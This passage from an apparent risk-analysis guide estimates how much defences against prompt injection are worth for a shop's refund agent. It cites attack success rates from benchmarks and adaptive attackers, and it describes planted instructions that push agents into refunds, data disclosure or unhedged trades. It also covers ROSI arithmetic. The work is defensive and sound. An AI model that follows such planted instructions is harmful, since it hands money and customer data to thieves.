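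When a team has too few records, it can ask people who know the attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They developed it for crimes that people commit with AI's help, where they also found too few incident reports for solid statistics. They separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes per year, because the two can change for different reasons. At the shop, a published trick would attract new thieves, while automation would let each thief write more often.

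Their experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four answers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons, especially where they disagree most, and each makes a second estimate. They don't have to reach a consensus, and the organisers combine the second estimates. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, which is too much for a shop with a $200,000 problem, but the shop could put the four questions to a fraud investigator, a developer and an outside security tester in an afternoon.

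The expected loss can depend as much on how the shop combines their answers as on the answers themselves. If the three best guesses were 40, 100 and 400 attempts, the median would be 100 and the mean 180. With the other factors unchanged, the expected loss would be $200,000 using the median or $360,000 using the mean.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They took twelve probabilities for a ransomware attack, falsified three, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. The expert, who knew that the scenario might contain false values, objected to all three. For example, they had raised the attacker's chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the expert proposed 60%.

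They conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity, but their evidence is limited to one forewarned reviewer and three large changes. The expert described two of the inflated estimates as only "a little high", so a smaller error might well have gone unnoticed. The test also can't show that the original estimates were right, and the notes behind all three included warnings that the source material was weak. The shop should still have someone outside the group review its figures, because a reviewer may catch large mistakes.

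### Chance of success in a test and in use

A test measures the attack success rate for one set of attacks on one version of a model. The shop needs the rate for the attacks thieves will send to its own agent, and the two rates can differ widely.

Developers publish their test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks come from public competitions in which people try to make agents obey planted instructions, like those that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts. For most models from other developers, the chance within 15 attempts was between 24% and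 53%.

The choice of attacks raises these rates in one way and lowers them in another. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on many models, so they are probably stronger than the average hostile email. But Anthropic left out models that the contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. The published rates therefore measure attacks designed for other models, whereas a thief who wants refunds will design attacks for the shop's model.

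New attacks can also change the score of an old model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In the Fable 5.1 card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8%. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

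### Attackers who adapt and try again

Published defences have done far worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their original tests. To measure adaptive attacks, Gray Swan built Shade, an automated attacker that improves by learning which of its attempts work. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then let it make 200 attempts in each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Some runs added probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

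| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

On the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time, but Shade succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark, yet Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. A shop that chose its model by the fixed benchmark could therefore have picked the one that is easier for a determined attacker to fool.

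Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, because real attackers can't practise on the test scenarios and they risk detection each time they try. The first reason applies to the shop, but the risk of detection matters less there, because a thief can write from a new address every time at almost no cost and can tell from the reply whether the attempt worked. The shop's true rate probably lies between the results of the two kinds of test.

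Repeated attempts also make a defence look less effective. The probes cut Shade's successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the number of scenarios in which Shade eventually succeeded by only 42%. The same effect appears with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, in a test where the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts the success rate was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

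The shop can calculate how repeated attempts would weaken V. Suppose V cuts the chance of success per email by 70%, from 20% to 6%, and attempts are independent. Among thieves who each send ten emails, the share who succeed at least once falls from 89% to 46%, a reduction of 48%. With thirty emails each, it falls from almost 100% to 84%, a reduction of only 16%. If every thief kept writing until one refund came through, V would prevent no thefts and would only raise the average number of emails per theft from 5 to about 17. V's value therefore depends on stopping people from trying again, for instance by refusing automatic refunds to a customer account after several blocked requests.

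The attempts are not really independent, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. If each attempt had a 9.26% chance of success in all 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken every one, but nine were never broken. The shop should test refunds and the disclosure of addresses separately, since one average could hide a weakness in either.

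### The effect of the model

Attack success rates also depend on the agent's task. The attack that reached a success rate of 78.6% against Opus 4.6 when the agent used a screen failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to the shop's agent. But Du and colleagues measured a success rate of 40.6% for GPT-5.4 on customer-service tasks. The shop's figure of 20% is plausible for some models and much too high for others. At 2%, the expected loss would be $20,000, and a defence that removed 70% of it would save $14,000, compared with $140,000 at 20%.

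A newer model isn't always safer. According to VentureBeat, Shade's attacks succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, then on 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Part of the change may come from how the tests were run, because Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning after a default setting changed.

Published comparisons for the later models are favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheap Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but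 mostly when operating a screen, which the shop's agent never does. The shop could therefore consider Haiku 5.5, but only after testing attacks on its own agent running on each of the two models.

### Loss per success

The shop can use its accounts to estimate the cost of an ordinary theft, by adding the refund, the staff time spent investigating, and any payment to the customer whose order the thief used. Losses from disclosed customer data are harder to estimate, because a small shop may never have had such a loss.

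Average losses from surveys of data breaches are a poor guide to what the shop would lose, because they cover incidents at other companies that were serious enough to be called breaches, while most of the successful attacks on the shop are small frauds. Casoria and colleagues used a US average of $10.22 million per breach. If the shop applied that figure to its 20 successful attacks a year, it would expect to lose $204 million annually. Dividing a survey's average by the number of stolen records doesn't solve the problem, because some costs, such as legal advice, are much the same for ten records as for ten thousand. The shop would do better to price one specific incident, such as the disclosure of 500 addresses, by adding up the costs of letters, legal advice, staff time and lost customers.

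A few very large losses can dominate an average. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems in which an LLM agent trades options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In one common trade, the agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each and buys a protective contract that lets it sell them at $95. The agent earns $100 for the pair, so it can lose at most $400. A planted news item could persuade the agent that the protective contract is a waste of money. Without that contract, the maximum loss is $9,900, which occurs if the shares become worthless. If one attack in twenty caused this maximum loss and the others lost $400 each, the average loss would rise from $400 to $875.

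Other trades have no maximum loss. An agent that promises to deliver shares it doesn't own must buy them at whatever the price has become. Wang and Saxena found that 13 of the 26 systems could incur an unbounded loss, and that 17 could trade without a person's approval. Of the 22 that could place orders, only four calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it beforehand. The researchers scored the systems from code and documentation and did not attack them, so their results show how large a loss could become but not how often one would occur.

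The shop's average could hide a similar tail. Suppose 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $2,000 each and the hundredth costs $802,000, perhaps because a thief extracts the customer database. The average is still the assumed $10,000. But with 20 successful attacks a year, the shop would see no large loss in about four years out of five. In each of those years it would lose $40,000, and it might conclude that its expected annual loss was $40,000 instead of $200,000. Even after five years, there would be a 37% chance that it had seen no large loss.

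More data on ordinary thefts would not give the shop a reliable estimate of its mean loss, because the mean depends heavily on rare, large losses. Analysts often describe long-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest loss. A lower exponent a means a longer tail. The mean is a × m/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. If m is $2,000 and a is 1.25, the mean is $10,000 and the median is about $3,500. If a is 1.1, the median rises only to about $3,800, but the mean rises to $22,000. Data from 20 thefts would not be enough for the shop to tell these two cases apart.

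Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have such a tail, because the ranges their experts gave reflect uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of individual losses. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The shop would therefore make one estimate for ordinary thefts and another for a rare disaster.

One very large loss can greatly change an average. In November 2026, The Record reported that thieves had stolen about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the previous month. If 1,000 other companies had lost $1 million each, adding Binance would raise the average loss from $1 million to about $7.3 million. How much of Binance's loss to attribute to AI is also unclear. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked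 an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A defence around that tool could have saved the whole $6.3 billion if the thieves had no other way in, but it might have saved nothing if they had one. Before using any large incident to justify a defence, a team should ask whether the attackers could have succeeded another way.

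### What an insurer's terms can reveal

An insurance quote can provide an outside check on estimates of rare, large losses, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. The premium is normally higher than the claims the insurer expects, because it also has to cover administration and profit.

Suppose an insurer offers to pay the part of any incident between $50,000 and $500,000, for $30,000 a year. In the two-part example above, the shop expects one large loss every five years. The insurer would pay $450,000 for each, so expected claims would be $90,000 a year. A premium of $30,000 implies that the insurer expects such a loss at most once in 15 years. Either the shop is too pessimistic or the insurer set the premium for an ordinary business without considering the agent. The shop should ask whether the policy covers payments that its own software makes on a stranger's instructions.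 If the policy excludes them, the low premium is not evidence of how often they happen.

An exclusion is also only weak evidence that the risk is high. The insurer may have too few past claims to set a price. It may also fear that many customers will claim at once, because one new attack could work on every company that rents the same model. If its policy has an exclusion, the shop would have to pay for a disaster itself.

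### The reduction from each defence

The shop assumes that adding V to an agent with no other defence would remove 70% of the shop's expected loss. The figure is 60% for P and 50% for M. The table gives one set of changes that would produce these stand-alone reductions.

| Defence in place | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Average loss per success | Expected annual loss | Stand-alone reduction |
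|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | $10,000 | $200,000 | – |
| V | 100 | 6% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| P | 100 | 16% | $5,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| M | 100 | 20% | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The shop can't add the three reductions together, since they come to $360,000 and it only expects to lose $200,000.

For V, the shop can collect attacks that succeed against the undefended agent and count how many V stops. If V stopped 140 of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in losses would be about 64% to 76%, or $127,000 to $153,000 a year. That range accounts only for sampling error. If thieves learned to word their emails so that 12% succeeded despite V, the reduction would fall to 40%, or $80,000 a year. The shop should pay a tester to spend several days trying to defeat V, and base its estimate on the attack success rate the tester reaches by the end.

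P's benefit depends heavily on rare, very large losses. In the example where one loss in 100 is $802,000, limits that capped it at $302,000 would halve the average loss to $5,000 without preventing any thefts. A test that only counted successful attacks would not measure this benefit. If there are no such large losses, P can reach its 60% only by blocking ordinary thefts or making them smaller.

M detects 80% of attacks, so it can halve the expected loss only if its alerts prevent 62.5% of the loss from the attacks it detects. This assumption is demanding when alerts wait an average of 22 hours for review, but more plausible if software holds the flagged refunds until then. If the reviewer also dismissed a quarter of the real alerts, M's reduction in expected loss would fall to 37.5%, or $75,000.

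All three estimates keep the number of attempts at 100, but a defence may change it. Murray and colleagues note that more attackers may try when the chance of success is high, but their calculations leave this out. If half the thieves gave up because V blocked their emails, the expected loss would fall from $60,000 to $30,000. If they sent twice as many emails instead, the expected loss would be $120,000, and V would save $80,000 a year.

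## Dividing risk reduction by cost

The shop now has an annual cost and a reduction in expected loss for each of its three defences: output validation (V), permission scoping (P) and monitoring (M). Security teams have compared such figures for about fifty years, sometimes subtracting one from the other and sometimes dividing one by the other. The two methods can rank the same defences differently.

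### Where the formulas come from

Security specialists call the expected annual loss the annualised loss expectancy (ALE). An early version appears in the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), which advised federal agencies on protecting their computer centres. In one example, a power failure could delay a centre's work by an hour (a loss of $3,000, with an annual probability of 0.75), four hours ($21,000, 0.31), eight hours ($67,000, 0.10) or a day ($260,000, 0.09). Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives $38,860 a year, of which the day-long delay accounts for $23,400.

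The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) simplified the calculation with a procedure based on the work of Robert Courtney of IBM. Teams round each loss to a power of ten and choose its frequency from eight steps, from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. The shop expects 20 successful attacks a year at $10,000 each, a total of $200,000. The nearest step is once in ten days, for which the guideline's table gives an annual loss of $300,000. Such estimates are accurate enough to find the serious risks, but too rough for choosing between V and P.

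Both guidelines subtract the cost of a defence from the loss it prevents. The result is the net benefit:

net benefit = reduction in expected loss − cost of the defence

Some early calculations of the return on security investment (ROSI) also subtracted the cost of a defence from the loss it prevented. *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending* (Berinato, 2002) describes a University of Idaho project on intrusion-detection software. The software cost $40,000 and prevented 85% of an expected annual loss of $100,000, which the article presents as a return of $45,000. *Return On Security Investment (ROSI) A Practical Quantitative Model* (Sonnenreich, Albanese and Stout, 2005) later proposed a method for comparing organisations' security.

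The usual modern formula divides by the cost. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from the EU's network security agency, defines it as:

ROSI = (ALE × share of the loss prevented − cost) / cost

In ENISA's example, a company suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, so its ALE is €75,000. Anti-virus software that costs €25,000 a year and blocks 80% of the attacks would save €60,000, giving a ROSI of 140%.

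Return on control divides the reduction in expected loss by the cost, without subtracting the cost first. For the anti-virus software, it is 2.4. When both measures use the same figures, return on control equals ROSI plus one, so a defence breaks even at a return on control of 1 or a ROSI of zero.

HackerOne's *Making the Business Case for AI Security* applies the return on security investment (ROSI) formula under the name "return on mitigation". In its example, a flaw in a lending model has a 15% chance of causing a $3.5 million loss, and fixing it costs $65,000. Each dollar spent prevents $8.08 of expected loss. Subtracting that dollar leaves a net return of $7.08, or 708%. The two figures are easy to confuse. HackerOne sells security testing, and its example assumes that the fix removes the whole risk.

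For the shop, the formulas give these results:

| Defence | Reduction in expected loss | Annual cost | Return on control | ROSI | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | $140,000 | $47,000 | 2.98 | 198% | $93,000 |
| P | $120,000 | $37,500 | 3.20 | 220% | $82,500 |
| M | $100,000 | $53,000 | 1.89 | 89% | $47,000 |

P has the highest ratio, but V has the highest net benefit. V costs $9,500 more than P and prevents another $20,000 in losses, so each extra dollar prevents about $2.10 in losses. If the shop can buy only one of the three, it should choose V unless it has a better use for the $9,500.

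### The case for ratios

The ratio of risk reduction to cost works best when a team has a fixed budget and many small options. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated such choices and compared several ranking methods with the best possible selection. Ranking by this ratio achieved 98% to 100% of the maximum risk reduction at every budget except the smallest. Simpler indices, such as probability times impact, achieved as little as 60%.

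The simpler indices do worse because they rank risks without considering what it costs to reduce them. Suppose a team has $100,000. One defence costs the full amount and would remove $120,000 of expected loss. Four others cost $25,000 each and would each remove $60,000. If the team starts with the largest risk, it buys the first defence, but if it ranks defences by risk reduction divided by cost, it buys the other four and removes $240,000 of expected loss.

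Cox chose conditions that favour indices, in which the components of risk were statistically independent and no option changed the value of another. The shop's defences affect one another, so the 98% does not apply to choosing among combinations of them.

The exception for small budgets also matters to the shop. With $50,000, it could afford V or P but not both. Ranking by ratio would select P, which would prevent $120,000 in losses, or 86% of the $140,000 that V would prevent. The remaining $12,500 would go unspent because the shop can't buy part of a defence. With a larger budget and many cheaper options, the unspent money would matter much less.

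Another advantage of ratios is that they can rank defences even when nobody knows how many attacks to expect. The number of attacks multiplies every reduction equally, so it doesn't affect the order of the ratios as long as the costs stay the same. If the shop faced 40 attacks a year instead of 100, P would still rank above V, at 1.28 against 1.19. P's net benefit, however, would overtake V's, at $10,500 against $9,000. But the team still needs the number of attacks to decide whether a defence is worth buying. With 40 attacks, M's ratio would be 0.75, so the shop would lose money on it.

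Many security teams don't calculate return on security investment (ROSI). The FAIR Institute's *From Gut Feel to Gains* reports that most practitioners in a set of surveys and interviews did not use it, and that difficulty in quantifying risk was one of the main reasons. Research on agents offers them limited help. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that the largest group of studies it reviewed discussed the cost of defences only in qualitative or theoretical terms.

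### A measured comparison of three defences

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, calculated the return on control for three defences on the same application. They built a retrieval-augmented generation system, which looks up documents related to a question and gives them to a language model before it answers. Its document collection held 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. If no document matched the question closely enough, the model answered without one. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

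The researchers used Garak, an automated testing tool, to attack the system in five ways:

- Personal data attacks tried to extract the names and numbers.
- Latent injection hid instructions in the retrieved text.
- Prompt injection put instructions in the attacker's own message.
- Attack generation used a second model to write prompts that would provoke particular failures.
- Divergence attacks tried to make the model repeat text the attacker supplied.

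They then repeated the attacks with each defence in turn. Attribute-based access control limited which documents the system could retrieve. Redaction used Microsoft's Presidio software to find and replace personal details in retrieved documents before the model read them. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails checked each finished answer against a set of rules and replaced it if it broke any of them.

Moulton and colleagues used Laplace's rule of succession to turn test results into probabilities. If s of n attacks succeed, the estimated chance of success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). All 50 personal data attacks succeeded against the undefended system, which gives 51/52, or about 98%. With redaction, none succeeded, which gives 1/52, or about 2%. The rule never gives zero, which is sensible because 50 failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail.

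The size of each loss is assumed to follow a triangular distribution based on IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. The probability rises in a straight line from a minimum to a most likely value, then falls in a straight line to a maximum. For personal data, these three values are $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. The mean is their average, $185,000, so it depends heavily on the maximum.

Finally, they ran 10,000 simulated trials for each scenario. Each trial used the Laplace probability to determine at random whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss from the triangular distribution. The average loss per trial for personal data was $181,223, close to the $181,442 from multiplying $185,000 by 51/52. The simulation was therefore unnecessary for calculating the averages, but it did show how likely the losses were to exceed any given amount.

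Each cell below gives the number of successful attacks and the expected loss.

| Attack | Attempts | No defence | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50, $181,223 | 0, $3,157 | 0, $3,685 | 50, $180,077 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160, $73,310 | 18, $8,856 | 160, $73,043 | 160, $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500, $53,718 | 0, $94 | 500, $53,682 | 500, $53,613 |
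| Attack generation | 25 | 1, $2,598 | 2, $3,838 | 0, $1,208 | 1, $2,624 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138, $2,863 | 146, $3,021 | 138, $2,807 | 143, $2,894 |
| Total expected loss | – | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | – | – | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Access control and redaction protected personal data almost equally well. Access control leads because it also reduced the two kinds of injection, which redaction did not.

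The 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails is probably noise from the simulation. The number of successful attacks stayed the same in four classes and rose by five in the fifth, so the expected loss should have increased by about $100. The apparent saving of $1,456 arose because the simulation drew slightly different random losses. The result also applies only to the tested configuration, and Moulton and colleagues suggest that more tuning or broader rules might improve it.

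### Testing the study's ranking

Moulton and colleagues assigned every defence the same annual cost, $30,000, so that differences in the ratio would come only from differences in expected loss. Dividing three numbers by the same amount cannot change their order, so the study ranks the defences by how much loss they prevent and provides no evidence about which prevents the most loss per dollar.

A modest difference in cost would change the ranking, even without allowing for sampling error in the tests. Access control prevented 1.64 times as much loss as redaction, so it would rank below redaction if it cost more than 1.64 times as much. With redaction at $30,000, that limit is about $49,300. If one attack of each kind occurred every year, access control would still have the higher net benefit until its cost passed about $145,000. Between those two costs, a team that used the ratio would choose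 redaction and get the smaller net benefit.

The ratio also compares an annual cost, $30,000, with the expected loss from one attack of each kind, $313,712. A return of 9.83 is therefore correct only if the full set of five attacks happens once a year. At one set every two years the ratio would be 4.9, and at one every ten years it would fall to about 1. Redaction would break even at one set every six years. A company that received many injection attempts but few attempts to extract personal data would also need to weight the five classes differently, which would favour access control.

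The cost of lost function is also missing. Moulton and colleagues modelled access control by making the documents unreachable, which prevents leaks but also stops the system from answering any question that depends on them. A real access policy would preserve more function by letting authorised staff reach the documents, but an attacker who took over an authorised account could reach them too.

Including the cost of lost answers could easily reverse the ranking. Access control itself costs $30,000 a year, so another $19,300 a year in lost function would bring it to the $49,300 limit. If each unanswered question cost $4 to handle, as a wrongly blocked request does at the shop, about 13 a day would add that much. Redaction also has a cost not counted here, because some users may need the names it removes, but it leaves the rest of each document readable.

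With access control, successful prompt injections fell from 500 to none. This is hard to explain, because the injected instructions arrive in the attacker's own message and hiding documents should not stop them. If prompt injection were excluded, access control's ratio would be 8.0, and it would lose first place if it cost 1.35 times as much as redaction.

A stronger model would lower all the ratios. Almost every personal data and injection attack succeeded against the small model in the study, whereas Gray Swan's attackers had a 0.1% chance of success per attempt against Claude Fable 5.1. If the undefended system's expected loss had been a tenth as large, even a $30,000 defence that stopped every attack would have had a return of no more than 1.05. The study's method is more useful to other teams than its ratios, because they can apply it with their own models, attack frequencies and costs.

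### What a ratio leaves out about scale

A defence that costs $1,000 and prevents $10,000 of losses has a return on control of 10. One that costs $50,000 and prevents $150,000 has a return of only 3, but its net benefit is $100,000, compared with $9,000 for the first. If the two address different risks and the team has $51,000, it should buy both. With $50,000, it can afford only one, and choosing the one with the higher return would give up $91,000 in net benefit.

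The 1979 guideline contains a closer case. Measure A prevents $34,000 of annual losses for $10,000, and measure B prevents $42,000 for $17,000. A has the higher ratio, 3.4 against 2.5, but B has the higher net benefit, $25,000 against $24,000. Choosing B over A costs another $7,000 and prevents another $8,000 of losses, or about $1.14 per extra dollar. An agency that could get a better return on that $7,000 elsewhere should choose A.

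A manager can avoid much of this confusion by reporting both amounts. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security ROI* (2007) advises security managers to drop the term ROI and say something like "My project will cost $1,000 but save the company $10,000." A finance director can calculate the ratio of 10 from these amounts, which reporting the ratio alone would hide.

### How bookkeeping changes a ratio

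The ratio also depends on whether the team counts a harmful side effect as a cost or subtracts it from the benefit. The shop counts V's 5,000 wrongly blocked requests as a $20,000 cost, so V's return is $140,000/$47,000, or 2.98. It could instead treat them as losses V causes and subtract the $20,000 from the losses V prevents. The return would then be $120,000/$27,000, or 4.44. V's net benefit is $93,000 either way.

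Applying the same rule to every defence doesn't solve the problem, because the shop could reasonably choose more than one rule. P causes $5,000 in abandoned tasks and $15,000 in staff approvals, and the shop could count either amount as a cost or as a reduction in benefit.

| Treatment | V | P |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything as a cost | 2.98 | 3.20 |
| Subtract lost function from the benefit | 4.44 | 3.54 |
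| Subtract lost function and approvals from the benefit | 4.44 | 5.71 |
| Net benefit under all three treatments | $93,000 | $82,500 |

P ranks first under the first and third treatments, and V ranks first under the second. Let B be the benefit, C the cost and x the amount that moves. Moving x changes the ratio from B/C to (B − x)/(C − x) but leaves the difference at B − C. If B is greater than C, the ratio rises, and the increase becomes very large as x approaches C. If B is less than C, the ratio falls. As long as x is smaller than C, the ratio stays on the same side of 1, so the choice of treatment can change which defence ranks first but not whether a defence's benefit exceeds its cost.

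A vendor can therefore easily improve a defence's score by reporting only the subscription as the cost and deducting staff time and false alarms from the savings. ENISA warns that people can manipulate ROSI to justify a decision, though its example concerns the estimates of loss and probability. Before comparing two published ratios, a team should find out which costs each includes in the denominator.

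It is also easy to count the side effect twice. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) lists the handling of false positives among the costs of a defence, but also recommends measuring benefits "net of induced costs". A team that did both for V would calculate $120,000/$47,000, or 2.55, and understate the net benefit by $20,000.

The same guide overstates the benefit in its own example, in which an email filter would cut a bank's expected annual loss from $850,000 to $283,000. The guide calculates a first-year ROSI of 21% by comparing the full $850,000 with the $700,000 installation cost. But the filter prevents only $567,000 of that loss, so the correct ROSI is −19%, before counting the first year's subscription.

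The timing of payments also matters, because money that a company spends today could have earned a return elsewhere. Stogner and Voicu describe a consulting firm that pays $700,000 for a filter at the start and $100,000 in each of the next three years. The filter prevents $400,000 of losses a year, or $1.2 million over the three years, and costs $1 million, so its ROSI is 20%. But if the firm requires a 15% annual return on its money, $400,000 saved in the third year is worth only about $263,000 today. After this adjustment, called discounting, the filter loses about $15,000.

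Discounting matters less for the shop, since it pays most of its costs in the year it gets the benefit. At a 15% discount rate, V's $30,000 build cost would come to about $18,450 a year over two years instead of $15,000. V's return on control would fall from 2.98 to 2.77, and P's from 3.20 to 2.97.

Once the shop has built V, the build cost should not count in the decision to keep it. The 1979 guideline recommends counting only annual maintenance for existing measures, because the agency has already spent the installation money. V would then cost $32,000 a year and have a return of 4.38, above P's 3.20. But V's ratio applies to the decision to keep running it, while P's applies to the decision to start building it.

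## How uncertainty distorts the ratio

The shop used a single value for each input, such as 100 attacks a year, to calculate returns on control of 2.98 for output validation (V), 3.20 for permission scoping (P) and 1.89 for monitoring (M). It knows most of these values only roughly, so the ratios are imprecise. Some common ways of handling the uncertainty also make the ratios too high.

### The least certain input

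P removes 60% of the expected loss and costs $37,500 a year. If the shop knows only that it faces between 10 and 1,000 attacks a year, P prevents between $12,000 and $1.2 million of losses a year, and its return on control is between 0.32 and 32. Even if the shop knew P's exact cost, the highest possible return would still be 100 times the lowest.

When inputs multiply, their uncertainty is easiest to express as a log error, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of an estimate. A log error of 0.5 means that about two estimates in three fall within a factor of 1.65 of the truth. Independent log errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the 95% range for the number of attacks is 10 to 1,000, its log error is 1.17. If the log errors are also 0.5 for the chance of success, 0.5 for the average loss and 0.2 for P's cost, the ratio's log error is 1.39. Removing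 the error in the cost would lower it only to 1.37.

Counting attacks in old emails would help much more. Scoring the shop's planned sample of 100,000 would probably narrow the range to about 43 to 197 attacks a year. P's return would then be between 1.4 and 6.3 if the other inputs were held fixed. The ratio's log error would fall to about 0.8 with all the errors included.

### The average of a ratio

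Suppose a defence prevents $120,000 of losses a year and is equally likely to cost $20,000 or $80,000. Its return is 6 at the lower cost and 1.5 at the higher, for an average of 3.75. Dividing the $120,000 by the average cost of $50,000 instead gives a return of 2.4.

The shop should use 2.4. If ten companies bought this defence, five at each cost, they would spend $500,000 and prevent $1.2 million of losses, or $2.40 for each dollar spent. The average of the two ratios, 3.75, gives both cases equal weight, although the companies spend four times as much in the second. Using that average can reverse a decision. If the defence prevented only $40,000 of losses per company, the average would be 1.25, so the defence would appear to save money, but the ten companies would spend $500,000 to prevent $400,000 of losses.

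Health economists face the same choice when they estimate the cost of a unit of health gained. In *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) showed that the ratio of averages follows from the theory behind such analyses, and that the average of ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. The average of ratios also depends on whether loss prevented is divided by cost or cost by loss prevented. In the example above, the average cost per dollar of loss prevented is $0.42, which corresponds to a return of 2.4, but averaging the returns directly gives 3.75.

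The mistake is easy to make in a simulation, because a program can divide benefit by cost in every trial and then average the results. It should average the benefits and the costs separately, then divide. The two methods can give very different answers. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, an essay on evaluating charities, gives the example of a project with a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2% chance of saving one. If the project costs $1,000, averaging the cost per life over the two outcomes gives $952, but dividing the cost by the average number of lives saved, 49, gives about $20.

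The average of ratios is even less reliable when the denominator can come close to zero. Wakker explains that if costs and effects both follow normal distributions, the average of their ratio doesn't exist, because extreme values keep the sample average from converging. A defence that also saves tokens could have a net cost near zero. A 1% chance of getting a $120,000 benefit for $100 would by itself add 12 to the average return.

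### Small tests

When Moulton and colleagues compared three defences, access control stopped all 50 attempts to extract personal data. By Laplace's rule, the estimated probability that an attack succeeds is 1/52, or 0.019. If the true probability were 0.058, all 50 attempts would still fail 5% of the time, so 0.058 is the one-sided 95% upper limit. With the study's average loss of $185,000, the expected loss per attack is about $3,600 at Laplace's estimate and $10,800 at the upper limit, three times as much. Lowering the upper limit to 0.019 would take about 155 attempts without a success.

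Using the upper limit lowers the return on control for access control only from 9.83 to about 9.6, because the loss without any defence is so large. A company that could not survive a leak should therefore consider the remaining loss as well as the return.

Simulation also adds error. Access control and redaction both stopped all 50 attempts, so the expected loss from this attack should be $3,558 for each. The simulation gave $3,157 for access control and $3,685 for redaction. Moulton and colleagues fixed the random seed to make their results reproducible, but the scenarios evidently still received different random draws.

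The same noise explains most of the 0.05 return for NeMo Guardrails. The personal data attacks account for 79% of its apparent saving, even though all 50 succeeded both with and without it. With 10,000 trials, the average loss from those attacks has a standard error of about $1,100 in each case, so chance could easily produce the $1,146 gap between the two averages.

### Choosing the highest estimate

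A team that compares many defences and buys the one with the highest estimated return will usually get less than it expected, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten defences all have a true return of 2, and the logs of the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate is typically 2 × e^(0.5 × 1.54), or about 4.3. A company that spent $50,000 on that defence would expect to prevent about $215,000 of losses but would prevent only $100,000.

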